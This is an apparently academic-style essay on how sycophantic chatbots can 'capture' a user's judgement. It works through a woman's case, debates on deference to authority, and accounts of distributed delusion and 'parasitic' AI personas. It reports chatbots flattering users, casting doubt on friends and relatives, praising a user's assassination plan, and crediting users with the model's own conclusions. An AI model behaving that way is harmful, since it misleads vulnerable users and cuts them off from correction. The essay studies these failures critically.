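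Defining capture by the person's condition leaves open who is at fault, just as saying that a man has a broken leg doesn't settle whether he was careless or somebody had left a hole in the pavement. Klenk worries that the hidden-influence account of manipulation seems to blame the victim, because if a buyer can prevent manipulation by spotting it, a buyer who misses it seems partly at fault. He thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on the manipulator. That is reasonable for an act, but capture is a condition, and a condition has to be a fact about the person in it.

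### The company behind the chatbot

Critics might reply that the company that runs the chatbot was the manipulator. If it earns more when people keep coming back, it has a reason to tune the chatbot's replies to encourage that. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. They also warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

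On Klenk's account, there is a strong case that the company manipulated the woman into using the chatbot. It aims to have her return tomorrow evening, and it may not care whether its method shows her any good reason to. But it doesn't follow that the company manipulated her into leaving her firm, which nobody there intended. Replies that favoured staying would have served its purpose just as well, provided she kept typing. Similarly, a casino owner who removes the clocks wants his customers to lose track of time, but he doesn't intend for one of them to miss his daughter's birthday. He may still bear some blame for it, as the company may for what happened to the woman. The company's blame would be greater if it could have foreseen the result, but this would be closer to negligence than to manipulation.

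The reply also works only if the company has something to gain. Suppose the surveyor runs a freely available model on his own laptop, so nobody earns anything from his evenings or will ever see what he typed. Zehr found sycophancy in open models of this kind, and it could mislead the surveyor just as badly. Some cases may be both manipulation and capture. If a company discovered that agreeable replies were making people unable to decide things without its product, and kept the replies agreeable for that reason, it would intend the capture too.

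### Gaslighting

Gaslighting is the human behaviour most like capture. It is the item on Irving's list in which he makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. Philosophers, including Kate Abramson, have recently begun to study it in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as trickery, because the victim comes to a mistaken view of how reliable her judgement is.

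Suppose the woman's business partner had done this to her. Whenever she complains about a contract, he tells her that she agreed to it in March and that she forgets things when she is tired. After a year of this, she no longer trusts her memory of any meeting and asks him what was decided. Most manipulation affects one choice and leaves the person able to judge the next, but his has damaged the trust in her own memory that she would need to catch him. Her conclusions now depend on what he says, and she checks them by asking him. She therefore meets the first two conditions for capture as a result of being manipulated.

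A gaslit person may not meet the third condition, because she can know that she is relying on someone else. She does so because she thinks her own mind is failing. A sycophantic chatbot usually does the opposite of gaslighting. Smith and colleagues note that sycophantic replies can reinforce users' existing judgements, which seems likely to make people more confident in themselves, like the surveyor, who feels as sharp as ever.

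Akbulut and colleagues classify gaslighting as a way of making people doubt their own perception, and they list making people doubt the information they get from those around them as a separate manipulative tactic. The replies about the accountant and the sister resemble the second tactic. They left the woman's opinion of herself intact and lowered her opinion of everyone who might have corrected her. The two tactics are alike in that each leaves her with a single source she still believes.

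The contrast in confidence doesn't always hold. A chatbot could tell a user that she is misremembering, and might do so every evening if its instructions gave it a reason to. A user can also become more confident in her conclusions while becoming less able to reach them alone. The woman is surer than ever that her partner has been excluding her, yet she couldn't judge the accountant's email without the chatbot. She may have noticed only that she is more confident.

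The difference affects how other people can help. A gaslit person often suspects that something is wrong, even if she thinks the problem is with her, so she has a reason to talk to somebody. A friend can then truthfully tell her that her memory is fine and that she should trust it. Similar reassurance would not help the surveyor, because he has been reading it in the AI system's replies every evening for three months.

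## How capture differs from relying on a trusted source

When the historian told the surveyor that half of his churches stood on newer sites, the surveyor couldn't realistically have dug up the foundations to check. He should have taken the historian's word. The remedy for capture by one source is often to depend on another, so the problem with capture can't be dependence itself.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that most of what anyone knows rests on other people's word. Someone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer has probably never seen the data, and might not be able to assess them if they had. Scientists also rely on one another, because a large experiment needs so many specialists that none of them can vouch for all of it. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer than to think for oneself.

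### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority for you if they are much better placed than you to find the truth about some subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) surveys the debate about how to respond to such a person. The boldest answer is preemption, which Joseph Raz defended mainly for political authority and Linda Zagzebski extended to belief. On her view, once you learn what the authority believes, that fact should replace your own reasons on the matter, not just be added to them.

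Raz's argument is about track records. In an invented example, a stamp dealer judges by eye whether stamps are genuine and gets 70 out of 100 right, while a piece of software gets 90. The more weight she gives her own opinion, the worse she does. She gets 90 right if she follows the software on every stamp, 86 on average if she trusts her own eye on every fifth stamp, and 70 if she overrules the software whenever they disagree.

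Even so, she loses something by discarding her own opinion. Jäger reports an objection from Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's view together with a good reason of one's own supports a belief better than the authority's view alone. The dealer's numbers support this objection. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the two will agree on 66 stamps in 100, and their shared verdict will be right about 95% of the time. On the other 34, the software is right only 79% of the time. She should still follow it on every stamp, so Raz is right about what she should conclude, but by comparing its verdicts with her own she can tell which conclusions are less certain.

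An authority may also have overlooked something. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him that 5,500 was enough, prescribed a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. That was probably wise, since the instructor knew the route by heart, but Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the higher figure.

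### An authority that has gone wrong

Jennifer Lackey's objection to preemption is more serious. Someone who grows up among white supremacists will choose authorities by that community's standards, and may conscientiously judge that its leaders are more likely to be right than she is. If their views then replace all her own reasons, she has no way left to discover that they are wrong.

In *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), Thomas Grundmann argues that we should typically defer to experts without using any of our own reasons about the subject. According to Jäger, Grundmann replies that a layperson can still assess a source without expertise, by checking whether other authorities disagree with it, whether it has made a mistake in logic, or whether its claims conflict with what is known in another field. Jäger answers that all of these checks may be unavailable in a thoroughly corrupt community.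 Jäger's own reply is that the supremacists' leaders aren't authorities at all, because a real authority has to be better placed to know. He admits that this is no practical help to people who have picked the wrong authorities.

Grundmann's reply may not help the person in Lackey's example, but it shows where deference ends and capture begins. The dealer can let the software replace her reasons about every stamp, as long as she keeps her own reasons for trusting or doubting the software. A captured person has let the source replace both kinds of reasons. The accountant's email gave the woman with the catering firm a reason to doubt the chatbot, but she relied on the chatbot to judge how much weight to give the email.

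The two kinds of reasons are hard to separate. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something because the authority says it. One way to manage this tension is to do the two at different times. A patient might compare surgeons for weeks, then stop asking questions once she has chosen one. C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher of value capture, describes trust in a way that fits this second stage, as an unquestioning attitude that people can take towards objects as well as other people. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. She could hardly climb otherwise, and nobody has time to keep checking everything they rely on.

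An unquestioning attitude need not be permanent. A sensible climber inspects her rope before she sets off, and would start questioning it again if she saw a frayed strand. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, describe what Dan Sperber calls epistemic vigilance, the mental mechanisms people use to assess who is telling them something, how plausible it is and why they are being told. These mechanisms can work without conscious effort, so someone can trust a source and still notice when it starts to go wrong. Jäger similarly argues that people can lower their guard without dropping it completely, in reply to Arnon Keren, who thinks that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard and so giving up one's own reasons.

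The stamp dealer's case shows why it helps to stay somewhat on guard. Suppose forgers learn to beat the software, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, below her own 70%. She has been following it on the 100 stamps she sees each month, but she also sends a fifth of them, chosen at random, to a laboratory that tests the paper and ink. The number of errors she finds in those 20 results rises from about two to about eight. If her rule is to stop relying on the software after any month with six or more errors, she has an 87% chance of catching the fall in the first month, and only about a 1% chance of a false alarm in a normal month. Once she catches it, she goes back to judging by eye. A captured dealer with the same software checks its verdicts by asking it to look again, so his accuracy falls to 60% without his knowing.

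This works only if the check is good. If the first dealer had compared the software's verdicts with her own opinion, the two would have agreed on about 11 stamps in 20, down from about 13, and she could easily have attributed the drop to chance. She also needs a good enough alternative to the software. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses the worry that specialists who always defer to an AI system will lose the skill to challenge it. If years of deferring had reduced the dealer's own accuracy to 55%, she would have done worse without the software even after discovering that it was failing.

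### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

Many definitions of epistemic authority require the authority to hold beliefs or to testify, and AI systems may do neither. Rico Hauswald therefore proposed a wider definition in a 2025 article on artificial epistemic authorities. As Bell (2026) summarises it in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, an authority is anything that provides indicators of truth strong enough that a person should adopt the attitude they suggest. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. He also doubts that a new definition would help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe. He would rather treat the systems as if they were human witnesses, unless their differences from humans matter to the question, and compare them as one compares experts, by their track records, their biases and whether they agree with others.

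Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. "Bullshit" here means talk produced without regard to whether it is true. Hauswald replied in the same journal (SERRC, 2026), asking in the title of the reply why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) is also sceptical, and denies that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise.

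Lange accepts that some AI systems could qualify as authorities, but he doesn't think their outputs should replace a user's own reasons, which is known as preemption. He argues that the objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Because a system performs so well in general, users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A system also lacks the hesitation and visible reasoning that let people catch a human expert's mistakes. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis gets no other reasoning to replace it. These last two points apply more to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which will explain itself at length if asked, although its explanation may not accurately reflect how it reached the answer.

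Lange proposes instead that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system; when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors; when a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees; and when the user has reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

This list is more useful for understanding capture than a decision about whether AI systems are authorities. A user can follow Lange's rule only if she can recognise these situations herself.

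### Four conditions for sound deference

The dealer's case and the debate about authority suggest four conditions that separate sound deference from capture:

1. The person has grounds for trusting the source that do not come from the source. The dealer's laboratory results are such grounds, and the software's stated confidence is not.
2. The trust covers a bounded domain, because a good record with stamps is little evidence about paintings.
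3. The person has a working way to withdraw. She would notice if the source failed, and she has something else to fall back on.
4. The source is answerable to others, who can catch mistakes that this person would miss and do something about them.

Someone who loses the first and third is close to capture. The second limits how much damage a bad source can do, and the fourth provides some protection when the person's own checks fail. (Researchers at Anthropic draw a related line, between deference and disempowerment, in a study of real conversations.)

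A doctor usually satisfies all four conditions. The patient can't assess the diagnosis, but someone else licensed the doctor, and he doesn't ask her about unrelated matters such as his pension. Jäger borrows an example from Zagzebski in which a doctor whose advice has always been sane tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient would stop trusting her and could see somebody else, and a regulator could stop her practising. Human sources can also fail the conditions. A healer who tells patients that all other doctors are corrupt, and whose patients believe it, fails the first and third.

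An encyclopedia covers almost every subject, but it is still bounded, as the second condition requires, because it doesn't advise readers on their own decisions. It describes partnership law, for example, without advising anyone to leave a partner. Readers can follow its references to works that its editors didn't write. It also gives every reader the same article, so a specialist who finds a mistake can have it corrected for people who would never have noticed. Even if nobody is personally liable for the mistake, any reader can challenge it.

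A chatbot can satisfy the first condition if the user has compared its answers with other sources, or has seen independent tests of its accuracy on the kind of question she asks. Tests on mathematics are poor grounds for trusting its opinion of her business partner. Her trust may also rest mostly on how sensible the replies sound, and that evidence comes from the chatbot itself. Meeting the second condition is largely up to her, because the chatbot answers questions about tax and marriage in the same tone.

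The third condition is easy to misjudge, because anyone can close the app. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) explains why being free to change one's mind may not be enough. He adapts an example about Claire, who was brought up to believe that white people are superior and later learns that there is no scientific evidence for it. AI could make this belief harder for her to drop. Propagandists could use AI to target her, it could help to keep her in an online bubble that leaves out opposing voices, or it could keep showing her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, that tempt her to keep the belief even though they show no causal link. Claire remains free in principle to revise the belief, but Coeckelbergh calls keeping it "the cheaper option".

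Coeckelbergh is mainly concerned with social media, and Claire, unlike most captured people, already wants to change her mind. His point about how hard that is still applies to the woman with the catering firm. To give up the chatbot's view of her partner, she would have to reconsider what she concluded over two months of evenings and perhaps apologise to her sister. People may also consult other sources less. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik cite research in which people spent less time comparing sources when they used a chatbot than when they used a search engine.

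She might try to test the chatbot by arguing with it, but this is circular because she is checking the source against itself. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 2,310 scripted scenarios in which a simulated user challenged the model's first answer with remarks such as "That's baseless". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, although they validated the user in 85%. The rate at which they abandoned the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Every model faced the same kinds of challenge, so a user who objects to an answer may learn more about which model she is using than about whether the answer is right.

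The same study is partly encouraging on the third condition. After a challenge, the models referred users to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies to questions of fact. The scenarios didn't include personal relationships, so they don't show whether a chatbot would have sent the woman back to her accountant.

Chatbots meet the fourth condition less well than an encyclopedia does. Outsiders can test a model, and a court or regulator may be able to act against the company, but normally only the user sees the reply she gets. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees a related difficulty for research. On the account she considers best, scientists who rely on one another need to trust colleagues who can take responsibility for their part of the work, and an AI system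 can't take that responsibility. People can still rely on AI, as they rely on thermometers, but somebody has to take responsibility for the instrument.

### A system that is nearly always right

Suppose the dealer's software gets 99 stamps in 100 right, and she can no longer find its mistakes herself. That alone doesn't mean she is captured. If she tells customers that the software passed a stamp and that she can't check it, she is deferring openly. If she would believe the laboratory over the software, she still has an independent check. But if she asks the software what to make of the laboratory's reports, and thinks she has developed a superb eye, she meets all three conditions for capture, however accurate the software is.

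It is less clear that this is bad for her. She wants to know which stamps are genuine, and she nearly always does. *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) finds no real tension between inquiring autonomously and deferring to authorities for knowledge that one couldn't acquire oneself. Capture can be beneficial even when the source later fails. Suppose the software used by the dealer down the road was right 90% of the time for one year and 60% of the time for the next. He would get 1,800 of 2,400 stamps right over the two years, while a dealer who never used the software would get 1,680.

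But the dealer who used the laboratory gets 1,910, if she notices the problem after the first bad month. Captured people gain by following a good source, but they could get nearly all of that gain while keeping a way to stop. With software that is 99% accurate, the checks will feel like a waste, since 20 tests a month would find an error only about once in five months. Their purpose is to protect her if the software fails, and she could reasonably do fewer of them for stamps than for medical diagnoses. She could also leave the testing to someone else, as most people do with medicines, as long as she would hear about a failure and believe it.

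Capture by an accurate system can also mislead other people. A collector who consults ten dealers about an expensive stamp thinks he has ten opinions. If all ten follow the same software and mistake its verdict for their own, he has only one, and none of them can tell him so. He would have avoided the mistake if the dealers had openly deferred to the software. Jäger adds that good teachers want their pupils to understand where they went wrong, and a dealer who receives only correct verdicts may never learn what makes a stamp genuine. Schneider (2025) predicts more broadly that misplaced trust in chatbots will combine with other factors to reduce human autonomy over time.

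These considerations apply however often the software errs, but they don't make every case equally bad. If laboratories keep testing the software and can have it withdrawn, the captured dealer has lost little more than some understanding. The woman with the catering firm is in a worse position. Nobody has a record of how often chatbots are right about whether to leave a business partner, so she can't defend her reliance on the chatbot by saying that it is nearly always right.

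## How an opaque, responsive system can take over a person's judgement

By the eighth week, an observer could have learned more about how the woman with the catering firm would judge her partner's next email by asking the chatbot than by asking her. She would still have answered in her own voice and with real feeling, but the assessment would have come from the chatbot.

The anthropologist Emma Cohen (2008), in *What is Spirit Possession?*, distinguishes two concepts of possession. In executive possession, people believe that a spirit enters someone's body and temporarily displaces that person's agency. They attribute what the body does to the spirit's beliefs and desires, and often call the person by the spirit's name. A member of an Afro-Brazilian religious group told Cohen, "I don't remain in me." In pathogenic possession, people believe that the spirit causes illness or bad luck but leaves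 the person's identity unchanged. Cohen retells the case of Amna, a Sudanese woman who suffered for years from headaches, cramps and vomiting, eventually accepted that spirits possessed her, held a costly ceremony for them and recovered.

Capture resembles executive possession in that the woman's own assessment is no longer the best guide to what she will conclude. The comparison otherwise fails, because she remembers every evening and answers to her own name, and capture doesn't require a second agent with intentions.

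Pathogenic possession is closer to the woman's case. Cohen argues that people think of this kind of spirit mainly as a contaminating substance, and only secondarily as something with thoughts and goals. If we leave out the spirit, the idea describes a person who keeps her identity while something from outside affects her, perhaps until somebody diagnoses it. We can make this comparison without claiming anything about machine minds. It is imperfect because Amna knew that she was ill, while the woman feels better than she has for months.

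The comparison with possession may also seem more apt than it is. Cohen suggests that possession beliefs spread easily because people readily think of a person as separable from a body. Cohen and Barrett's *Conceptualizing Spirit Possession* reports a series of studies that support this kind of explanation. If they are right, people would find the comparison compelling whether or not it described chatbot users accurately.

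### Four sources to consult

Two properties could let a chatbot affect someone in this way. One is opacity, which means the user cannot see how or why the system produced its answer. The other is responsiveness, which means the system adapts each answer to what the user has just said, including her doubts. Suppose the woman had taken her question about leaving to four different sources.

| Source | Can she inspect how it reached its answer? | Does it respond to her? | If she disputes a reason | If she is simply unsure |
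|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarot cards | No | No | There is no reason to dispute | No reply |
| A book on partnership law | Yes | No | She can look up what it cites | No reply |
| A mediator who shows her reasoning | Yes | Yes | The mediator must defend the reason or reconsider | A reply she can examine |
| A chatbot | No | Yes | It can offer a different reason | A reply fitted to her doubt |

She draws the Tower, a tarot card that traditionally signifies upheaval. She can't object that the card overlooked the money her partner put into the firm, because the money had no effect on which card she drew. But if she is still unsure, she can learn nothing more from the card. If she shuffles and draws again, she has a 1 in 78 chance of getting the same card, so she will soon get contradictory answers. To go on believing in the deck, she would have to explain the contradictions herself, as the Azande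 of central Africa did for their poison oracle.

She reads in the book that a partner who pays the firm's debts can usually reclaim the money, with a citation to the statute. She can look up the statute and may find that the law has changed. She can't learn from the book whether a man who never mentioned the payments was being kind or secretive, so she has to decide that for herself.

The mediator advises the woman to stay because the payments show commitment. The woman answers that he recorded them as loans against her share. The mediator's conclusion depended on the payments, so the mediator has to address this or change the advice. Responsiveness helps here because it lets the woman's own information affect the advice.

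The chatbot also gives reasons, which makes it seem similar to the mediator. Suppose it says her partner hid the payments to gain control, and she then finds an old email in which he mentioned them. The chatbot concedes the point and says the real problem is that he never asked her. Its conclusion stays the same, perhaps because it never depended on the payments. It may have depended on how she worded her first message, or on training that rewarded agreement. She can't see either influence, so she has no grounds to object to it specifically, and the chatbot will answer any general doubt she raises.

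This is an argument, not an experimental result, and real sources don't always fit the table neatly. People often don't know why they believe what they do, so the mediator may also have come up with the stated reasons afterwards. A chatbot that links its claims to documents is easier to inspect, at least on questions of fact. A fortune-teller who talks to clients as she turns the cards is both opaque and responsive, although clients can't consult her for free late every night.

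Few people can turn to a patient mediator, either. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done without it. The woman might have asked blunt strangers online, but she might also have asked a husband who always took her side, or brooded alone.

### Being moved by something that isn't a person

The woman knows she is typing to a program. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that this knowledge isn't enough to protect her, because people are often moved by characters they know to be invented. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. In such a game, a cup can be a prop that stands for a stethoscope. The text of a novel is also a prop, which prescribes what readers should imagine. Someone watching a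 horror film about snakes feels something like fear without believing there is a snake in the room.

Readers can't warn Dostoevsky's Prince Myshkin about what is coming because a novel's text is fixed, but a chatbot's text changes with what the user types, and the two create the fiction together. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and chose his personality. The chatbot then gave Leo two other lovers in the story. Ayrin told a reporter that she didn't believe Leo was real, but that he had real effects on her life.

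The idea of make-believe explains feelings better than beliefs. People frightened by a film about snakes don't usually go home and search the garden, but the woman is about to act on what she has read. Voinea and colleagues answer that chatbots are "leaky" fiction. A novel's chapters and ending give readers a chance to put it down and reflect, but a chatbot is always available, in a window that looks just like the one for texting friends. That seems to explain Leo's case well. It fits the woman less well, because she never set out to pretend. She pasted in real emails and wanted real advice. At most, make-believe explains why the replies could comfort her even though she knew that nobody was sorry for her.

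### From a useful answer to a way of deciding

Her capture could have happened in six steps. Evidence supports some of them, but the sequence as a whole is conjecture.

In the first week, the chatbot gives her useful answers. It explains a tax form and drafts a polite email to a client who owes her money, and the client pays. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, cite research on automation in which people accepted confident recommendations too readily and checked them less, especially under time pressure. She could plausibly start checking the chatbot's answers less too. The trust it earned on tax forms may also carry over to its advice about a friendship, though this is only a reasonable guess.

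Next, the chatbot adopts and elaborates on her framing. She types that her partner "left me out of the tasting again", and it responds by discussing how painful it is to be repeatedly left out. She hasn't mentioned telling him that she would be at her son's school that day, so the chatbot can't take that into account.

This step has the best support. The tests of sycophancy described earlier found that models often take the user's side. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) doubts that developers can train this away completely, because a chatbot has information about most of a user's life only through what the user types. Osler writes that if someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepts the story and suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer. The online discussion of *Folie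 à Machine*, an essay on epistemic capture, compares chatbots with cult leaders. Many people will find a cult leader's own doctrine ridiculous, but a chatbot with no agenda can elaborate whatever each user is most ready to believe.

In the third step, she contributes to the analysis and so feels like its author. On the twelfth evening she writes that the problem isn't the tasting but who gets told things. The chatbot calls this a striking insight, although it had said much the same thing three evenings earlier. Tuor and Claude (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, call this "attribution laundering", in which the model does substantial thinking and then credits the user with the result. Their paper is an essay, with an AI model as its second author, and it describes the mechanism without measuring how often it occurs. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly warn that users may lose the ability to audit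 an answer while still believing they understand it, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework. So this step is still mostly conjecture. Her feeling of authorship also has some basis, because she supplied the incidents, though the chatbot decided how much each one mattered.

The fourth step is to accommodate her doubts. In the fourth week she types that she may be judging him unfairly. The reply praises her for asking and explains that being fair to him doesn't mean ignoring her own needs. It treats her doubt as a sign of good character and leaves the conclusion unchanged. Chatbots can do this. Alnasser and colleagues reported percentages which imply that at least half of the models' replies to a challenge both validated the user and kept the original claim, although none of those challenges concerned a personal relationship.

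If the system tends to agree with the woman, it should also agree with her doubts and tell her that she has been unfair. Sometimes it probably would. When it doesn't, one possible explanation is that it weighs her single sentence of doubt against four weeks of stored complaints. Another is that praising her doubt may be the most agreeable reply, because it lets her feel both fair-minded and wronged. We can't tell from her case alone which explanation is right, or how forcefully she would have had to object to change the conclusion. Mathematical models of this feedback loop have to make assumptions about this.

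By the fifth week she interprets other people through the chatbot. It has never met her sister, so when it replies that her sister has always avoided conflict, it can only be drawing on something the woman typed, perhaps after an argument about Christmas. She now mistakes her own passing complaint for an outside opinion, and it counts against her sister, the one person who had urged her to wait. The evidence for this step is thin, little more than the correlation that Akbulut and colleagues found when a chatbot cast doubt on other sources.

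Finally, consulting the chatbot becomes her way of deciding. Her partner invites her to lunch, and she opens the chat before she has asked herself whether she wants to go. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, a newsletter piece, describes an analysis by Anthropic researchers of 1.5 million conversations, in which users asked for help with intimate apologies, wanted their grievances confirmed and had the chatbot settle moral dilemmas. These requests don't show that the users had stopped deciding such things for themselves, since someone can ask for a draft apology and throw it away. The idea that the habit of consulting a chatbot replaces the ability to decide is again conjecture.

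### Thinking that takes place in two places

Osler would question the assumption that the woman's judgement and the chatbot's output are separate. Her argument builds on the extended mind, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In their example, Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind.

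For Osler, a tool becomes more integrated into someone's thinking the more they trust it, the easier it is to reach, the longer they use it and the more closely it is tailored to them. Otto's notebook is highly integrated, unlike a metro map that a tourist uses for a weekend. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can be at least as integrated as the notebook. If it lists a nonexistent museum among Otto's favourite places, and perhaps generates a picture of him there, he may come to remember visiting it. On Osler's view, the mistake is then part of his remembering and not just bad information he received.

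Osler focuses mainly on mistakes that begin with the user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his Replika chatbot companion, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and later called the plan wise. Police arrested Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and a later assessment found that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler describes the case as an example of a distributed delusion, a false belief that spans a person and an AI system and develops through their exchanges.

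Osler thinks that chatbots are especially good at sustaining such beliefs because a user can treat them as both a tool and a companion. Chail used Sarai to store and refine a plan, but Sarai was also what Osler calls a quasi-Other, something a user treats as another person without necessarily believing that it is one. People ordinarily rely on each other to confirm what is real, as when Osler hears a ringing noise and asks her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot appears to offer the same confirmation, but it starts from the user's own description of the world. Osler also speculates that Sarai's confirmation helped to turn Chail's belief into action.

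This account makes some sense of the woman's claim that she finally thought it through. If the chatbot had become part of her thinking, the claim is true of the larger system of her and the chatbot. But something could still have gone wrong, because that system contains no check on itself. Integration can't be the whole problem, since Otto depends on his notebook far more than she depends on the chatbot. He is reasonably safe because the notebook contains what he wrote and doesn't explain away what other people tell him.

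### Parasites and willing hosts

In 2025 Adele Lopez proposed a more alarming term, "parasitic AI". Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners had become absorbed in conversations with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. From around April 2025, many of these users reported that they had "awakened" a persona, a character with its own name that claimed to be conscious. They began posting long statements that the persona had written. Some also posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or saved "spores", files they could use to revive the same persona on another company's model.

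In Lopez's account, the persona spreads and the user is its host. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic if the persona harms the user, for example by feeding false beliefs, while getting the user to spread the persona. Lopez notes that parasites in nature don't need intentions, but takes seriously the possibility that some personas pursue goals of their own. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and several tens of thousands. Because Lopez searched public posts, the sample favours personas whose users post about them, and it can't show how common such posting is among chatbot users.

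Several readers of Lopez's essay thought the comparison to a parasite misdescribed the users. A host doesn't usually volunteer, but these people often believed they were helping a conscious being in a precarious position. One critic suggested that this was misguided altruism, and another pointed out that they were adults, free to campaign for AI rights. Lopez replied that consent doesn't settle the matter, partly because the persona may have encouraged users' willingness by inflating their sense of importance.

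The objection holds against any suggestion that the personas use people against their will. It is weaker against the claim that some texts spread because they get people to copy them, since people copy chain letters willingly too. But the word "parasite" also implies harm, and Lopez judged most of the cases harmful from an impression formed by reading posts. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* offers a simpler explanation of the personas, which is that developers train a text predictor to play a consistent character that does what people like. A user who hopes to meet an awakened mind is then likely to meet a character that seems to be one, whether or not anything in the machine wants to be copied.

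The woman with the catering firm wouldn't count as a host, because her chatbot never asked her to post anything. Conversely, a person can share a persona's seeds every day without being captured, as long as they would still listen to a friend who told them the persona is only a character.

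## Why capture is hard to notice from the inside

The woman with the catering firm would sincerely say no if her sister asked whether the chatbot had taken over her judgement. So would a woman who had used the same chatbot just as often and kept her independence. Her sister couldn't tell from their answers which of them was captured, because a captured person mistakes the result for her own judgement.

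Capture is hard to notice from the inside partly by definition, since a woman who knew that she was only repeating the chatbot would not count as captured. But even an intelligent woman who wants the truth and looks for signs that something has gone wrong may not find them.

### A petrol gauge checked against itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described Roxanne, a driver who has no idea whether her petrol gauge works. In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day the gauge reads full, so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter full, and she notes that it was right again. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

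Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and few of them think Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge, since a broken one would have earned the same perfect record. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this a "no-lose investigation", because Roxanne knows beforehand that nothing she observes could count against the gauge. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man, and orders him to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. Even if every story is true, the king learns nothing, because a celibate jester would have told equally good ones. A woman who asks a sycophantic chatbot whether her partner has wronged her is in much the same position, except that she, unlike the king, doesn't know she would have heard the same answer either way.

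A user could ask the chatbot whether to trust it. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT, repeatedly asked the chatbot whether any of it was real. Barnett's example is Raymond, who visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight. Every knight will say yes, but so will every knave and half the fools.

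Suppose, for illustration, that the woman thinks the chatbot is equally likely to judge her partnership well or badly. She asks "Are you sure?" and it stands by its answer. If it would do that 90% of the time whether it judged well or badly, its reply shouldn't change her estimate. If it would stand by a good judgement 90% of the time and a bad one only 60% of the time, the chance that it judges well rises to 60%. A source's reply about its own reliability can therefore be evidence, but how strong depends on how differently it would reply if it were wrong, and she can't find that out by asking it. Asking repeatedly adds little, because each reply draws on the earlier ones. If, in the second case, she asked ten times, it stood by its answer each time, and she treated the replies as ten separate checks, she would end up 98% sure that it judges well.

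She may also judge the chatbot by standards she learned from it. She learned from it to look for patterns of exclusion, so it seems perceptive to her when its later replies point them out expertly. This is like checking a ruler against a line she drew with it. A standard learned from a source can expose the source's mistakes, as it can for the statistics student, but if the source meets that standard, this is only weak evidence that it is good.

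Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that using a doubtful source to check itself is not especially bad, and that her mistake was to believe the gauge about anything, even the petrol, before she had a reason to think it reliable. Others hold that she may trust an unverified gauge about the petrol, but may not use that trust to conclude that the gauge is reliable. If Barnett is right, the woman may have first gone wrong on the evening she first believed the chatbot about her partner, since its success with a tax form gave her little reason to trust it on that subject. On the other view, she may have been reasonable for weeks, until she used its replies to dismiss the accountant.

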